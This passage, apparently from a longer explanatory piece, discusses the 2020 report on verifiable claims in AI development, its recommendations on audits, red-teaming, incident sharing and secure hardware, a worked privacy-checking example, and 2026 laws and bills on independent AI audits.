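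Deng and colleagues found that practitioners still lack training and get uneven support from their organisations. Responsibility for documentation is still often unclear, and some practitioners worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise. In the few studies of finance, health care and human resources, where privacy or discrimination law already applies, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expert staff to carry it out. The geographical gap also remains, with only nine of the 161 studies including participants from Asia.

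Advice to managers also still concerns ownership and incentives. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* (Işık and Goswami, 2026) appeared in MIT Sloan Management Review, which had published Yang and her co-authors in 2020. According to the magazine's summary, Işık and Goswami advise companies to assign responsibility within each project, build ethics into everyday procedures and reward responsible behaviour. Interviewees asked for much the same in 2019, when many had no team or official role. People who do this work now are more likely to have the job title, but it does not give them the power to stop a product.

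## The 2020 report on verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer was keeping to them, because they usually had only the company's word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways to check. Yang was one of its 59 authors.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" compared AI with air travel. Passengers trust the laws, inspections and institutions behind an aircraft manufacturer rather than its advertisements about safety, and AI had few such safeguards. Competition made the problem worse, since a developer that can't tell whether its rivals are taking precautions has a reason to skip its own.

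The report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. A developer's promise to follow published data-handling rules meets this definition because others can compare the rules with what the developer did. A promise to act in society's interests is much harder to falsify. The definition refers to likelihood rather than proof, partly because methods for mathematically proving that software behaves correctly were still at an early stage for machine learning.

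### The ten recommendations

The report sorts its proposals into three groups. Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives and make their conduct easier to see. Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular AI system, and hardware mechanisms concern the computers it runs on.

**Institutions**

1. A coalition should set up a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits.
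2. Developers should run "red team" exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and share their methods.
3. Developers should try paying outsiders who find bias or safety problems.
4. Developers should share more information about AI incidents.

**Software**

5. Standards bodies should work out which steps developers of safety-critical systems must log.
6. Developers and funders should support research into how models reach their results.
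7. Developers should build, share and use tools that protect privacy in machine learning.

**Hardware**

8. Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or agree on how to use existing secure hardware.
9. At least one AI lab should measure in detail the computing power a single project uses.
10. Governments should fund much more computing power for academics, so that they can test companies' claims.

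Most of these recommendations are for research, trials or tools. Even the one on auditing is only to form a task force, because nobody had yet established good methods for auditing AI.

### Yang's part in the report

Yang is eighth of the 59 listed authors. The first five, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger, contributed equally and were the corresponding authors. The rest appear "roughly in order of contribution". Yang is third among them, which suggests that she contributed more than most, but the order doesn't show what kind of work she did. An author might have written, researched or reviewed one or more sections, and some also contributed ideas at a workshop.

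The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The 35 participants included Yang and the three other authors with a PAI affiliation: Peter Eckersley, Lisa Dyer and Brian Tse. The participant list doesn't give employers, so it doesn't show whether Yang had already joined PAI. Some participants then chose to help write the report. Experts drafted the parts they knew about, and the corresponding authors led the editing.

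The report does not identify who wrote each section, so it does not show which parts Yang worked on. Its discussion of incident sharing describes a PAI project, and its discussion of documentation cites her paper with Raji, but neither establishes that she contributed to those parts. The report also states that, except for the corresponding authors, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with everything in it, so its recommendations are not evidence of Yang's personal views.

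### Checking a privacy claim

One of the report's opening questions is whether a user can check how private a new translation system is before giving it sensitive documents. In a hypothetical case, a clinic wants to translate patients' letters, and the system's developer promises "complete privacy". The methods below come from the report.

Such a broad promise has to be divided into narrower claims before anyone can check it. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power often do this with a method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. They state a claim, collect evidence, and argue that the evidence supports it.

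| Claim | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff cannot read a letter during translation | A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, signs a statement of which software it is running | The clinic's computer checks the signature, and independent programmers check the published code |
| The developer keeps no copy | Logs of how the system stores and uses data | An auditor with access to the logs |
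| If the developer trains a model on the letters, nobody can extract them from it | Records of the random noise added during training to hide individual contributions, and tests for memorised text | A privacy expert with access to the model |

The argument for the claim about staff is that the published code never sends the letter to anyone, the signature shows that this code is running, and the enclave keeps everyone else out. The last step depends on the hardware, and researchers have sometimes found ways to break into enclaves, so the evidence makes the claim much more likely but not certain.

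This protection can also slow training and reduce accuracy. In one test that the report cites, training an image model in an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. That test used an ordinary processor. In 2020, the specialised chips that many large models need did not have enclaves.

The claim about training could mislead the clinic even if it is true. Differential privacy, the technique of adding noise, limits what anyone can learn about whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A patient might take "private" as a much stronger promise that nobody can use the model to infer anything about them.

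The clinic can do very little of this checking itself, so it has to trust programmers, an auditor and a hardware maker instead of the developer. This helps only if they are independent of the developer.

### The limits of verification

The clinic's question is fairly easy because it is narrow. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that people often care more about broad claims, such as the claim that a system is safe, which are harder to verify. Some important claims can't be verified at all.

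People may not check a claim even when they can. Consumers who care about privacy often choose a product for its convenience. If a check shows that a claim is false, the people harmed may have no power to change anything. Ananny and Crawford had raised a similar objection to transparency. The report responded that the law must require developers to provide evidence and must limit some uses of AI.

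The report also acknowledged that it concentrated on mechanisms its authors knew about. Fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, and the report said the workshop should have included more people of colour, people with disabilities and people from low-income communities. PAI's panels for ABOUT ML were small, but they did consult some of the people this workshop missed.

### Sharing AI incidents

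The report defines an AI incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. Companies mostly report their successes, because a company that publishes an incident helps others avoid the same mistake but bears the bad publicity alone.

The report proposes a way for companies to share incidents with fewer drawbacks. A neutral organisation would collect incidents from companies under non-disclosure agreements and remove details that identified the company. It or another organisation would put them in a secure database, where researchers could look for patterns. Regulators and customers would then know which dangers to ask a developer about. The report lists the staff and services this would need, but not who would pay for them. It also notes that outsiders would need another way to tell whether a company had shared everything.

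PAI had already begun building the AI Incident Database, which Yang supported as a program lead. But volunteers and contractors assembled the pilot from public information, so it did not test whether companies would share confidential incidents.

The AI Incident Database had grown to more than 1,200 incidents by November 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025), but it still depends heavily on its own editors. According to the database, its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has submitted 902 new incidents, far more than anyone else. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, wrote that the database had helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. But the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing their own records had not developed. PAI launched the database, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*,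 but a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it.

McGregor blames the law for much of the companies' reluctance. If someone sues a company, a court can make it hand over its written records of harm, and the most honest and detailed records may help the plaintiff most. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits pending the result.

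McGregor does not discuss the 2020 report, but this is a serious objection to its plan. Removing a company's name from a shared database protects its reputation, but the company still has the original record in its files.

McGregor advises companies to have lawyers and engineers work together to turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it. McGregor thinks governments should start by collecting reports of security incidents, because they have long done this for other software. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define many more kinds of incident and prepare for federal reporting.

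### Third-party auditing

An auditor can examine material that a company will not publish. Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have good reasons for some secrecy, but worried that developers could use the same reasons to avoid scrutiny. They proposed that an independent organisation get secure access to the unpublished material, compare it with the developer's claims or an outside standard, and report the result. It could check, for example, where training data came from or how thoroughly the developer had tested for safety.

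Documentation is a small part of this plan. The report cites ABOUT ML as one source of ideas about what developers should log, and suggests that auditors could build on datasheets and model cards. In the earlier hiring example, an auditor could test whether the written ban on automatic rejection was followed by checking whether recruiters had ever opened the applications at the bottom of the list.

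The report describes four possible arrangements:

- an independent body with government-backed power to impose penalties
- audits entirely within government, involving several agencies
- audits by one or more private expert organisations
- audits by the company's own staff, with some of the results made public

The last of these would not be a third-party audit at all.

The report left open whether developers, the wider industry or taxpayers should pay. One possibility was a "regulatory market", in which the government sets a goal, such as a certain level of safety, and private organisations compete to design and carry out the checks.

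A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one. The report expresses hope that auditors would want to protect their reputations, as accountancy firms do. It also considers licensing auditors, but questions whether one licence could cover such a varied field. Competition law also makes it harder for companies to organise checks together, since US courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for anticompetitive behaviour.

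Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues returned to the subject in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Seven of the 2020 authors took part, but Yang did not. The paper deals with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. By then, testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States had found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But most outside assessments still used only public information. When developers gave more access, they could strongly influence what assessors examined, when they examined it and what they published.

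The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so even the best audits of early 2026 still depended a good deal on trusting the company.

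Brundage and colleagues also called for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They wanted urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Laws on outside audits and testing

Some governments no longer rely on AI companies to act voluntarily. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring large AI companies to undergo annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Before the signing, Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the audits would cover the safety practices of companies that develop frontier models.

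The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough, since a company can faithfully follow a weak one.

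The bill would let a developer pay its auditor but would forbid either from having a financial interest in the other. Licensed organisations would face stricter rules and would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would also have a strong reason not to be lenient, because they could lose their licence if a model they had approved proved too dangerous, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice.

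The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill and likes that it does not write detailed technical standards into law. OpenAI has also endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill went to House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

Other proposals would require tests of the models themselves. Such tests are hard to design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. One federal bill would have the Department of Energy try to break through models' safeguards. Developers that refused to take part could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according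 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The House version of the bill has no such requirement, and the two chambers were still negotiating on 3 December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If they do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill will lapse.
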